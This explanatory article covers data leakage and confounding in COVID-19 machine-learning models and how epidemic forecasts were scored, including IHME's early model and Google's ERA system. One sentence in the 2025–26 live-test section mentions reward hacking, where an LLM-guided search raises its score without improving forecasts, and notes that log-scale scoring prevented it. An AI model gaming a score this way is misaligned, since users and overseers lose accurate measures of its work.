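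Some volunteers came from Test and Trace, the national testing service, where most people took a test because they had symptoms. Others came from REACT, a survey that tested a random sample of the population and supplied a larger share of the uninfected volunteers. As a result, most infected volunteers had symptoms, and they had them far more often than uninfected volunteers did. The correlation between having symptoms and being infected was 0.66, whereas it would have been about 0.15 in a random sample of the population with 2% infected. A program that could recognise a sore throat or a blocked nose would therefore appear to recognise COVID-19.

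When the team split the volunteers at random, with nobody in both the training and test data, the best model had an AUC of 0.846. They then built a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, balanced on age, gender, recruitment route and each of several symptoms. On this set the AUC dropped to 0.619, and training on matched data as well raised it only to 0.635.

Even the AUC of 0.62 may not reflect the effect of COVID-19 on how people sound. In one exploratory check, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from someone uninfected, which should have removed any trace of the virus. A simpler model's AUC should then have fallen from 0.60 to 0.50, but it fell only to 0.55. Background noise or unreported symptoms might explain the difference, though they don't regard the result as conclusive.

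Matching is a harsh test because it removes the whole link between symptoms and infection, including the part that is real, since COVID-19 does make people cough. So the team also simulated the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people. In this simulation, the audio model's AUC was 0.733, while a standard program that used only a symptom questionnaire and basic personal details reached 0.757.

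Combining the recordings with the questionnaire gave 0.787, a gain that was small but too large to be chance. It is less clear whether the gain was worthwhile, because when the team weighed the infections each method would prevent against the burden of isolating people needlessly, the combination was better than the questionnaire alone in some conditions and worse in others. On data from an earlier study by another group, the questionnaire scored 0.79 and audio scored 0.68. That dataset had the same imbalance, with symptoms in 84% of infected people and 49% of uninfected people.

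### Which of these failures count as leakage

The table sorts the COVID-19 cases into Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage, with examples from other fields for types that have no clear COVID-19 example.

| Type of leakage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | The team tests the model on its own training data | A model of severe COVID-19 tested on the same 105 children used to build it |
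| Joint pre-processing | The team fills gaps or balances classes before splitting the data | A civil war model whose authors filled gaps in training and test data together |
| Joint choice of inputs | The team picks inputs after looking at the whole dataset | 48 of 71 papers in a review of clinical epidemiology |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both training and test data | An "external" set of COVID-19 images that already contained both training sets |
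| Illegitimate input | An input gives the answer away or comes too late to use | A COVID-19 mortality model that used each patient's last measurements |
| Temporal leakage | The training data include information from after the test period | 11 of 58 papers in a review of software engineering |
| Dependent samples | Training and test cases come from the same people | Tissue images from one patient on both sides of the split |
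| Sampling bias | The test cases differ from the cases the claim is about | X-rays with telltale markers; children as healthy controls; volunteers who took a test because they felt ill |

(Testing a forecast on figures that officials have since corrected is a close relative of temporal leakage.)

Kapoor and Narayanan's count of 294 affected papers comes from 22 reviews, each of which found leakage in its own field. They call the count a lower bound because most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The count also depends on what one accepts as leakage. The 2022 version of the survey counted 329 papers, including all 62 from the 2021 review of COVID-19 imaging models. Their running list now attributes leakage to only 16 of those 62.

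The experiments on X-rays and coughs all belong in the last row of the table, sampling bias, which is also the type whose inclusion is most debatable. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not call it leakage. They include it because, as with the other types, a spurious correlation between the model's inputs and the answer inflates the score. DeGrave's and Coppock's teams both kept each person's data on one side of the split between training and test data, as textbooks advise, but their first results were still far too good.

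One way to classify a shortcut is to ask whether it would still work where someone intends to use the model. The style of a side marker revealed the answer in DeGrave's internal test but wouldn't at most hospitals, so it seems right to call that leakage. The same goes for the children's X-rays. Age is different, as in DeGrave's example of a model that classifies a patient as elderly and predicts a higher risk. If older patients really are more likely to be infected at the new hospital, the shortcut works there too and the test score was not inflated. The problem then is confounding, because the model responds to something that accompanies the disease, and a doctor who believes it has detected the disease in the lungs will be misled.

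The cough recordings involve both leakage and confounding. The drop from 0.846 in the random split to 0.733 in the simulated population is roughly the part of the score that came from how people volunteered. This is sampling bias, which Kapoor and Narayanan count as a form of leakage. The further drop to 0.619 comes mostly from removing symptoms as a clue. "Confounding" describes this second drop better than "leakage" because symptoms are a real clue that would be available in use, though a questionnaire could collect them more easily.

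Whether there is leakage also depends on what a model's makers claim. If the makers of the two-hospital model claimed only that it worked at A and B while those hospitals kept admitting the same mix of patients, the 90% figure would be correct. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish leakage from a failure to generalise, where researchers test a model fairly on one population and someone then uses it on another. The 4C Mortality Score, for example, predicted too many deaths when researchers tried it in other countries.

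These problems need different remedies. A team can delete duplicates or drop an illegitimate input in an afternoon. Correcting sampling bias requires different patients, or at least a matched selection from the existing ones, because splitting the data more carefully does not remove it.

### Whether better data could have rescued the models

Janizek and DeGrave found that the choice of network made little difference, but Janizek told Physics World that collecting better data had "a very sizable impact". They recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both infected and uninfected patients, so that recognising the hospital would do little to help a model predict infection. They also want doctors to help identify likely confounders before data collection starts.

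At least one team seems to have collected suitable data in the pandemic's first year. In 2020 Castiglioni and colleagues trained a model on 250 infected and 250 uninfected patients from a dataset they had collected themselves, and reported an AUC of 0.80. Maguolo and Nanni single out the study as free of the source-recognition problem, though its score was much worse than others at the time.

*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports a model whose AUC was 0.82 on later patients from its own source and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets, although the patients and the makes of X-ray machine were quite different. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each respond to a single irrelevant property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a program can separate a dataset's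 positives from its negatives, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three datasets that medical professionals had assembled had neither.

But it is hard to know when data are good enough. DeGrave's team thought the Valencia images were an improvement, but models trained on them did slightly worse at new hospitals than models trained on the crude mixture. Yet BIMCV, which comes from the same Spanish project as the Valencia positives, was one of the three datasets that passed the sharpness and contrast tests. The models may have done worse because DeGrave's team paired those positives with negatives from a separate, older collection. Passing such tests also rules out only the shortcuts that someone thought to look for. Steady performance at several hospitals doesn't prove that a model avoids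 shortcuts either, because it could be relying on age or sex, which are visible in X-rays everywhere.

More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Coppock's team had recordings from tens of thousands of people and still got a misleading score of 0.846 before matching. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) similarly says that adding X-ray images does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning, but that using less biased and more accurately labelled images can. It offers free software that checks large collections and picks out images for a person to review. Researchers are also still studying how far to trust the saliency maps that exposed the COVID-19 models' shortcuts. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026) examines whether a hospital can use the maps to detect when a model from elsewhere is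 making mistakes.

Good data also cannot help a model detect an infection that doesn't show on an X-ray. The 2022 model that performed consistently across hospitals detected only 45% to 52% of infected patients at its fixed threshold. Tabik and colleagues, who collected their own images in Spain and graded them by severity, reported 97% accuracy for severe cases, 88% for moderate ones and 66% for mild ones. Their network could not distinguish infected people without symptoms from healthy people.

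## Forecasts scored against what happened next

A team forecasting next week's deaths can't leak the answer into its test, because nobody knows it yet. Dated forecasts are so some of the cleanest evidence on how pandemic models performed. When they are wrong, the likely causes are a misspecified model, poor data and bad luck. The best-known failure came in spring 2020, before anyone was scoring forecasts systematically.

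### The bell curve behind the early US forecasts

On 26 March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, published forecasts of deaths and hospital demand for US states. Within a week, the forecasts came up at White House press conferences. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that in late March IHME projected 81,114 US deaths over four months, with a 95% range of 38,242 to 162,106.

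Most forecasters at the time used mechanistic models of how infection spreads. According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, IHME avoided these because they generally projected that most people would become infected unless governments acted, and most could not predict when deaths would peak and decline. IHME fitted a curve to the reported deaths instead. *Appendix B* (2020), its technical description, gives the formula for the cumulative death rate by day t:

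D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here erf is a standard S-shaped function, p sets the final level, α sets the speed and β is the day on which daily deaths peak. The daily death rate is the slope of this curve:

D′(t) = (pα/√π) × exp(−α²(t − β)²)

This is a bell curve. The formula depends on time only through the squared distance from the peak, so it gives the same number of daily deaths ten days after the peak as ten days before it. If daily deaths peak at 800 and were 400 ten days earlier, the model predicts 400 ten days after the peak, 50 after twenty days and fewer than two after thirty. The rise in deaths in effect determines how they fall, and the model cannot produce a second wave.

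IHME predicted the peak from the timing of measures such as school closures, with Wuhan as its reference point. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, objected that almost no region had completed its epidemic curve. The most complete curve was from Hubei, the province around Wuhan, and China had imposed stricter measures than other countries. They also doubted that distancing would work equally well everywhere. Their critique appeared on 14 April, less than three weeks after the first forecasts, and relied only on information that IHME could have had in March.

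A 95% range should contain the true figure about 19 times in 20. In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) compared IHME's next-day ranges with the deaths reported in each state.

| Forecast for | IHME model | States inside the 95% range | Fewer deaths than the range | More deaths than the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | First | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | First | 33% | 16% | 51% |
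| 1 April | First | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | First | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 April | Revised | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 17 April | Revised | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 29 April | Revised | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 May | Major revision | 45% | 47% | 8% |

With the first model, the daily count fell outside the forecast range in between 51% and 76% of states. Reporting delays make daily counts erratic, so nobody could have forecast them exactly, but a sound range allows for that. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) found that in New York State, the actual count fell outside the range for 45.7% of the forecasts IHME made in the last week of March for one to fourteen days ahead. The ranges for a week ahead contained the actual count more often than those for the next day, although the next day should be easier to predict.

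The way IHME calculated its first ranges explains part of this. Aravkin (2020), a member of the team, writes that they came from a standard statistical approximation. It measures how precisely the data determine p, α and β assuming deaths follow a bell curve, so the ranges left out the possibility that they don't. In early April the team switched to a more robust method, which repeatedly fitted the model to part of the data, recorded how far the resulting forecasts missed, and set the new ranges from those errors. Deaths then fell inside the range in far more states, but Marchant and colleagues attribute this to wider ranges, because the central forecasts had not improved. They doubt that ranges so wide were much use for planning.

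The bell curve itself remained a problem because, as Aravkin acknowledges, many real peaks were wider or lopsided. In April the team tried to fix this by adding together up to 13 bell curves with peaks two days apart, which allowed a flatter top or a slower decline. But the last curve peaked only 12 days after the middle one, so forecast deaths still had to fall steeply soon afterwards. From 17 April to the end of the month, the typical next-day forecast was too low, as would be expected if deaths were falling more slowly than they had risen. By then IHME had lowered its US projection to about 60,000 deaths by the end of August. *Giving Models and Modelers a Bad Name* (Etzioni, 2020) points out that the official toll had passed 68,000 by 4 May.

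That day IHME (2020) replaced the model with a hybrid of the curve and a transmission model. The hybrid accounted for people's movements, testing and the easing of restrictions, and it could predict a resurgence. The projection more than doubled, to 134,475 US deaths by early August (range 95,092 to 242,890). For New York, IHME had projected 10,243 deaths on 27 March and 15,546 three days later. The hybrid projected 32,132, above the upper limit of both March ranges.

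### How a forecast hub works

In early April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Before accepting forecasts, the Hub defines the question, for example how many COVID-19 deaths California will report in each of the next four weeks, and names the dataset that will supply the answer. Anyone may submit forecasts, using any method. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports 110 models and more than 92 million individual predictions by May 2022.

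Each week, teams submit a file in a common format. For deaths, the full format has 23 numbers, called quantiles, for every place and week. A forecaster who gives 300 as the 0.975 quantile believes there is a 97.5% chance of 300 or fewer deaths. The 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles bound a 95% range. The hub stores the files in a public archive, so a team can't later claim to have predicted something it didn't.

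The hub then combines the forecasts into an ensemble, one quantile at a time. Suppose five models give 120, 130, 150, 160 and 900 for the 0.975 quantile. The mean is 292, which is higher than four of the five, while the median is 150. The US hub first used the mean, then switched to the median in July 2020. The CDC published the ensemble every week and used it in official communications.

Scoring happens after the outcomes are known, and it relies partly on trust. In the US evaluation of death forecasts, teams changed or first submitted about 6% of the files more than a day after the deadline. They had to declare that they were fixing an honest coding error and had used only data available before the deadline. Officials also sometimes revise the death counts, so the score depends partly on when the hub downloads them.

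### The weighted interval score

A good score has to reward forecasts that are close to the truth and penalise false confidence. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the one that the hubs use, the weighted interval score (WIS). Take a range from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% range. Its interval score is:

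IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the range, or 0 if it is inside)

A wide range therefore costs something even when it is right. A miss costs more the more confident the range was: each death outside a 90% range adds 20 points, compared with 4 for a 50% range. If a forecast has a median m and K ranges, the WIS combines them as follows:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × IS over all K ranges] ÷ (K + ½)

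Suppose a cautious forecaster predicts 100 deaths in a state next week, with a 50% range of 80 to 120 and a 90% range of 50 to 170, and 140 people die. The median is off by 40, and half of that, 20, counts toward the total. The 50% range is 40 wide and misses by 20, so its interval score is 40 + 4 × 20 = 120, and a quarter of that, 30, counts. The 90% range contains the outcome, so its interval score is its width, 120, and a twentieth of that, 6, counts. The total is 56, and dividing by 2.5 gives a weighted interval score (WIS) of 22.4.

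A confident rival also predicts 100, but with much narrower ranges.

| Forecaster | 50% range | 90% range | WIS if 102 people die | WIS if 140 people die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80 to 120 | 50 to 170 | 6.8 | 22.4 |
| Confident | 95 to 105 | 90 to 110 | 1.8 | 35.4 |

Lower scores are better. A confident forecaster scores better than a cautious one when the prediction is nearly right, and much worse when it isn't. Over many weeks, forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe.

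A WIS of 22.4 might be excellent for a large state like California but terrible for a small one like Vermont. Evaluators therefore divide each model's score by that of a naive baseline, which predicts that last week's number will repeat, with ranges based on past weekly changes. They also adjust for differences in which places and weeks teams forecast. If the result, called the relative WIS, is below 1, the model did better than the baseline.

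### Deaths in the United States

More than 90 groups contributed forecasts to the US hub. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored the death forecasts from late April 2020 to late October 2021. It included only models with complete forecasts in at least 60% of the weeks, which left the ensemble, the baseline and 26 others. Of those 26, 17 beat the baseline, and the worst had more than three times the baseline's error.

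The ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61, meaning 39% less error than the baseline. Two individual models did nearly as well, at 0.63 and 0.64, but nobody could have picked them out in April 2020, and using the ensemble didn't require choosing one. The ensemble ranked first for a given place and week less often than any other model, but it was the only one to finish in the top half more than three-quarters of the time and the only one to beat the baseline in every location.

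The ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time. Most models were more overconfident, and three models' ranges contained it only 31% to 34% of the time. IHME's later model replaced the bell curve with a transmission-based approach but was still overconfident. In the results of Cramer and colleagues, it had a respectable relative WIS of 0.79, but its 95% ranges contained the outcome only 59% of the time.

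Forecast error grew with the length of the forecast and was about 76% higher at four weeks than at one week. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error was 2.9 to 4 times as high at 20 weeks as at one week, mostly because they had not allowed enough for the chance that deaths would rise. The baseline's accuracy fell even faster over the first month, so the models compared better with it at four weeks, when 19 beat it, than at one week, when 11 did.

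In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined closely, models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, a pattern the averages don't show. During the late-2020 wave in North Dakota and the Delta wave in Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. Only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. These errors suggest that the models were misspecified. An ensemble can't remove such errors, because if all the forecasts lag behind the epidemic, their median does too.

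However, judging models only on the weeks when the trend turned would be a mistake, because a model that predicted a dramatic turn every week would score very well in those weeks and be useless the rest of the time.

### Cases, and the problem of turning points

Forecasts of cases would be more useful than forecasts of deaths, because cases rise earlier and leave more time to act, but the case forecasts were much less accurate. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored 9.7 million case forecasts and found that only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did for the country as a whole. The ensemble was one of the few that did at least as well as the baseline in every state.

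Case forecasts did worst when the numbers were changing fastest. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the forecasts' 95% ranges. In November 2020 this was true even of the ensemble's forecasts for the following week. Models predicted an increase most often when cases were about to peak. The baseline, which always predicts no change, beat most teams while cases were rising or falling because its ranges were wider.

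The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures of this kind. In the last set it published, as Omicron took off, the true figure was outside the forecasts' 95% range in most places, whether they looked one, two, three or four weeks ahead.

The most accurate model for forecasting cases, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine learning models using weights its makers chose by hand each week. It beat the hub's ensemble on most measures. But it stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so its record leaves out two of the hardest periods to forecast. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether its success came from the models, the data or the hand weighting.

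Deaths are easier to forecast than cases, partly because case counts give advance warning of deaths. Almost all the death models used case counts as an input, and the case models had no comparable early signal. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, add that one infection typically leads to the next in less than a week, so a four-week forecast spans at least four rounds of transmission. If a forecaster assumes R is 1 when it is really 1.2, cases after four rounds will be about double the forecast.

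Their own results, from a hub covering 32 European countries between March 2021 and March 2022, show the same contrast. For cases, the ensemble's typical relative WIS rose from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four weeks, when it was barely better than assuming no change. For deaths, it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. The ensemble beat 83% of individual models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths. The typical individual score was 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline.

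The European hub also provides good evidence on how to combine models. It first used the mean of their forecasts, but switched to the median in July 2021 because a few anomalous forecasts had made the ensemble's ranges extremely wide. When Sherratt and colleagues recalculated the whole year both ways, the mean's error for deaths one week ahead was 1.81 times the baseline's, and the median's was 0.61 times. Giving more weight to models with a better record made little difference to the median.

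### The dispute over whether forecasting failed

John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner made the broadest attack on this work in a 2020 article, *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. Cripps and Tanner had also worked on the study of IHME's ranges by Marchant and colleagues. The three blamed the failures on poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates that moved a lot when inputs changed slightly, a lack of transparency, and groupthink. They worried more that governments were ordering severe lockdowns based on such forecasts without properly weighing the harm lockdowns do. They expected forecasting to continue and asked modellers to forecast a full range of outcomes and keep checking models against results.

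The early evidence was on their side. IHME's model had a wrong assumption at its centre and ranges that missed most of the time, and it was not alone. In New York State, *A Case Study in Model Failure?* compared several models and found that, with two exceptions that depended on which death count one used, none got within 10% of the actual daily deaths more than 30% of the time. (That is a demanding standard for daily figures, which are noisy.)

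The hubs did much of what the critics asked for, so their results are a fairer test. "Failed" is too strong for forecasts of deaths up to four weeks ahead, since the ensemble was clearly better than the baseline and its ranges contained the actual number of deaths almost as often as they should have. The word is about right for forecasts of cases during a surge, and CDC in effect agreed when it stopped publishing case forecasts. But the US scores begin in late April 2020, after deaths had risen in many places, so they can't show whether forecasts were good enough in March, when governments made the decisions that most concerned the critics.

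Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied to the three that pandemics are "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme outcomes are far more likely than under a bell-shaped distribution and account for most of the total harm. They argued that a single predicted number is therefore of little use, even if it turns out to be right, and that governments should act early to rule out the worst outcomes. They thus defended early action while conceding much of the case against point forecasts.

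Another defence is that people react to forecasts. The Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster* contrasts epidemics with the weather, since carrying an umbrella doesn't make a storm less likely but staying at home can change the course of an epidemic. If a forecast of 100,000 deaths frightens people into staying at home and 50,000 die, the forecast was wrong, but it may have saved lives. Cramer and colleagues also list this feedback among the challenges of forecasting.

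People's reactions to a forecast can explain why it was wrong months ahead, but they explain much less about the failures on record. A frightening forecast that people act on should turn out too high, whereas IHME's late-April forecasts were too low, and the hub's scores penalised models more for predicting too few deaths than too many. Infection usually precedes death by weeks, so reactions to a forecast published on Monday could not have changed Tuesday's deaths. A reassuring forecast might encourage people to relax and so turn out too low, but that would also take weeks to affect the death count.

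*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* defends IHME in particular, arguing that its critics mistook a conditional projection for a forecast. According to the paper, IHME was estimating what would happen if distancing measures stayed in place, and the public failed to see how grim the result was, given such an optimistic condition. IHME did state its assumption that existing measures would continue and that states would adopt the remaining ones within a week, or three weeks in versions from 17 April.

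The distinction is real, but it doesn't account for the early model's errors, and IHME itself called the results forecasts. Next-day forecasts hardly depend on future policy, yet the actual figures fell outside the ranges of most of those the first model made. The death toll also passed 60,000 before easing could have had much effect, since nearly everyone who had died by 4 May must have caught the virus before states began to ease their restrictions. The bell shape was an assumption about how epidemics behave, not a condition that a government could meet.

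### Influenza and other winter infections since the pandemic

CDC has run a similar exercise for influenza, called FluSight, since the 2013–14 season, with a break in 2020–21. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) scores forecasts of weekly hospital admissions from 39 models, including some that CDC classifies as AI or machine learning. Weekly admissions climbed from mid-November 2025 to a peak of more than 40,000 in the last full week of December. The ensemble ranked seventh and was one of 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction.

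Ranking seventh out of 39 is still a good result for the ensemble, especially since nobody knew beforehand which six models would do better. The timing of its errors is more worrying, because both its 50% and 95% ranges missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. Influenza is a familiar disease with years of past seasons to learn from, so a new virus and a shortage of data can't fully explain why COVID-19 forecasts went wrong at turning points.

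Schienle (2026) reports on a German forecasting hub that used eight models to predict visits to family doctors and severe hospital cases for respiratory infections in the 2024–25 season. Most models beat simple benchmarks, and their prediction ranges were generally well calibrated. They were also good at nowcasting, or estimating the current figure before all the reports are in. But many predicted a curve that was too flat and turned too early. They predicted that severe hospital cases would start to decline in late January, but the decline started in mid-February.

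The German ensemble was among the best performers, but unlike ensembles in earlier projects, it did not consistently beat individual models. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which collected forecasts from 13 teams over ten weeks in late 2020, had already found that the ensemble did well without clearly dominating. Small hubs may benefit less from combining forecasts, because a median of eight has fewer independent errors to cancel. That can't be the only reason, since FluSight had 34 teams and six models still beat its ensemble. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* uses the European hub's archive to study how many models an ensemble needs and which ones it should include.

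## Forecasts tested on past data and the effect of later revisions

Getting scores from a forecast hub can take a whole season, so many teams first run a retrospective test, applying a new model to a past season as if the outcome were still unknown. The test is fair only if the model uses only data that forecasters could have had at the time. This is hard to arrange because the figures for those weeks have since been revised.

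### Why old figures change

Health agencies publish counts before they are complete. They correct the figures later because some hospitals report late and some cases turn out to belong in another category. A data vintage is the dataset as it stood on a given past date, before later corrections.

The corrections are often large. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) compared the latest figure forecasters had for COVID-19 hospital admissions in each US state and week of the 2024–25 season with the figure after all corrections. Only a fifth of the figures changed by 1% or less. About 40% changed by more than 10%, and the largest change was 380%.

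Suppose a state had 100 hospital admissions last week, and that figure is final. This week it reports 80 because several hospitals haven't sent their numbers, and the agency later corrects the 80 to 120. Next week there are 140. A simple program predicts next week's admissions by repeating the latest weekly percentage change. When run live, it uses a fall of 20% and predicts 64, which is 76 too low. A researcher who runs it a year later on the corrected figures gets a rise of 20% and a prediction of 144, which is only 4 too high.

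This is data leakage. Splitting the data by date doesn't prevent it, because the revised figures for earlier weeks contain information that arrived later. The problem is worst when researchers compare a new model with forecasts that other teams made live, since only the new model gets the corrected figures.

Live forecasters can partly make up for incomplete data by nowcasting, which means estimating the final figure from the first count. If first counts are usually about two-thirds of the final figure, a first count of 80 is corrected to 120. But if hospitals report unusually promptly one week and the 80 is already complete, the correction adds 40 admissions that never happened. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that every data series the German hub used was subject to revision, so all the forecasting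 models needed a nowcasting step. Some models overestimated current figures in early January because of the Christmas break.

### An 11% gain over the CDC ensemble

The best-documented case of this kind of leakage involves an AI system from Google called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature in 2026) describes how it works. A user gives ERA a task, some data and a way of scoring the results. A large language model writes a program, and the system runs it, scores it and prompts the language model for an improved version. A tree search chooses which earlier program to rewrite next. It favours programs with high scores but also returns to ones it has rarely tried, so the system can abandon an approach that has stopped improving. For COVID-19, each run went through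 2,000 programs.

The team tested ERA on the 2024–25 season, forecasting admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. For each forecasting period, ERA chose a program based on its results over the previous six weeks. ERA's mean weighted interval score (WIS), a measure of forecast error, was 25.9, 11% lower than the CDC hub ensemble's 29.1.

For the test, Aygün and colleagues gave ERA the dataset as it stood on 1 May 2025, near the end of the season, although they describe the task as forecasting from "lagged and noisy real-time data". The teams behind the ensemble had worked from provisional figures each week. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that the test ignores differences in the data available on each forecast date, but in the supplement they attribute the gain to better prediction and reject the idea that it was a statistical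 artefact.

Bracher and Funk asked the team for its forecasts and received them. They sorted the 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the latest available figure later changed, then divided ERA's mean WIS by the ensemble's in each group. (The ensemble is a much harder standard to beat than the naive baseline that hubs normally use.)

| Later change in the latest figure | Share of cases | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
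|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.89 |

When revisions hardly changed the latest figure, ERA and the ensemble performed equally well. When revisions changed it by more than a quarter, ERA's error was 31% lower than the ensemble's. Of the 1,430 cases, the nine with the largest absolute corrections account for 20% of the overall difference in error. In those nine, the mean WIS was 189 for the ensemble and 88 for ERA. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024, when holidays disrupt reporting, account for 28% of the difference, although that was only one of about 28 weeks in the season.

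Leakage probably explains most of ERA's gain, but Bracher and Funk's table doesn't quite support their conclusion that it explains virtually all of it. Without the most heavily revised group, ERA is still 7% ahead, and it did better where figures changed by 1% to 5% than where they changed by 5% to 10%. Leakage could account for this too, because the groups depend only on the latest figure, whereas ERA also had corrected figures for earlier weeks, and a change of a few percent in a large state can mean dozens of patients. But ERA may also have been slightly better. Running it again on the data available at the time of each forecast would settle the question, but Bracher and Funk only re-analysed the forecasts it had already made.

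The same flaw weakens another result in the paper. ERA wrote its own versions of eight hub models from short public descriptions, and six beat the originals. A copy that uses corrected figures should beat an original that used provisional ones, even if its code is no better. The paper also reports 14 strategies that beat the ensemble, but that comparison covered only three weeks in April 2025. The team tried more than 30 strategies, so a few could have beaten the ensemble by luck.

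Emergency pressure can't explain this leak, because the project began years after the first wave, at one of the world's best-resourced companies, and the paper went through review at a leading journal. Bracher and Funk say that researchers who run retrospective tests on hub archives regularly use the wrong data, and that many mention it only as a limitation. They promised to link to any reply from Aygün's team, but their August 2026 version links to none. They don't doubt ERA itself, and call it impressive that the system matched the ensemble.

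### The live test of 2025–26

Google's team had meanwhile run a prospective test, which avoids the problem because teams submit their forecasts before the corrections exist. In November 2025 it began sending weekly influenza forecasts to CDC's hub, and it later added COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), another common winter infection. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of the machine-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles. Bracher and Funk say it ranked first for all three diseases.

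The evidence is strongest for influenza because CDC did its own evaluation in September. Shamsi (2026), in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, reports that Google's model came first. CDC excluded models that had submitted less than 75% of the required forecasts, leaving 39 of 53, so a team could not rank well by forecasting only a few easy weeks. In an April progress report, Google Research (2026) said its forecasts were at or near the top of the public rankings for influenza and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich of the University of Massachusetts Amherst runs those rankings, and he is also a consultant on the project and a coauthor of the paper by Martinson and colleagues. RSV had no public ranking at the time, so Google relied on its own analysis.

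This success is compatible with the leak in the earlier test, because a leak makes a test uninformative but does not show that the model is bad. The system had also changed. ERA picked one program for each period in the retrospective test, whereas the 2025–26 version combined several, an approach that had already helped human forecasters.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that models' performance varied by season and that no type of model was consistently ahead, so leading in one winter is limited evidence that a model will lead in the next. Leading for three diseases makes luck a less likely explanation, but the diseases spread in the same winter and the same system produced the forecasts, so the results aren't three independent tests.

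Martinson and colleagues also ran controlled tests on past data to see which parts of the system mattered. They found that scoring on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without getting better at the real task. On a logarithmic scale, a forecast that is 20% too high adds about the same error in every state, while on an ordinary scale the largest states dominate the average. The team also used an automated judge to check that each program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to implement.

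### One model tested both ways

Another influenza model, Influpaint, has results from both kinds of test for the same two seasons. In *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) represent a season as an image, with weeks along one axis, states along the other and brightness showing admissions. A diffusion model, the technology behind many AI image generators, then fills in the future weeks much as it would fill in a missing part of a photograph.

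| Season | Test | Rank by WIS | Outcomes inside the 50% range | Outcomes inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Retrospective, corrected figures | 5th of 33 | 48% | 85% |
| 2023–24 | Live | 24th of 27 | 29% | 72% |
| 2024–25 | Retrospective, corrected figures | 8th of 43 | 51% | 85% |
| 2024–25 | Live | 1st of 36 | 15% | 53% |

The 2023–24 ranks fit the pattern leakage would produce, but in 2024–25 Influpaint ranked higher live than in the retrospective test. The live and retrospective ranks aren't directly comparable, because the team kept improving the model and the live forecasts came from earlier versions than the one it tested afterwards. The set of competing models also differed. In 2024–25, Influpaint's live forecasts ranked first, but they ranked 11th when the scores were measured against the baseline.

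The pattern for the ranges is more consistent. In both seasons they contained close to the stated share of outcomes in the retrospective test but were far too narrow live. That would happen if the model treated provisional figures as final, and Lemaitre and Lessler say that Influpaint makes no allowance for reporting delays. The older versions' ranges may also have been too narrow for other reasons. A hospital that planned around the 2024–25 live ranges would have seen admissions fall outside the 90% range almost half the time.

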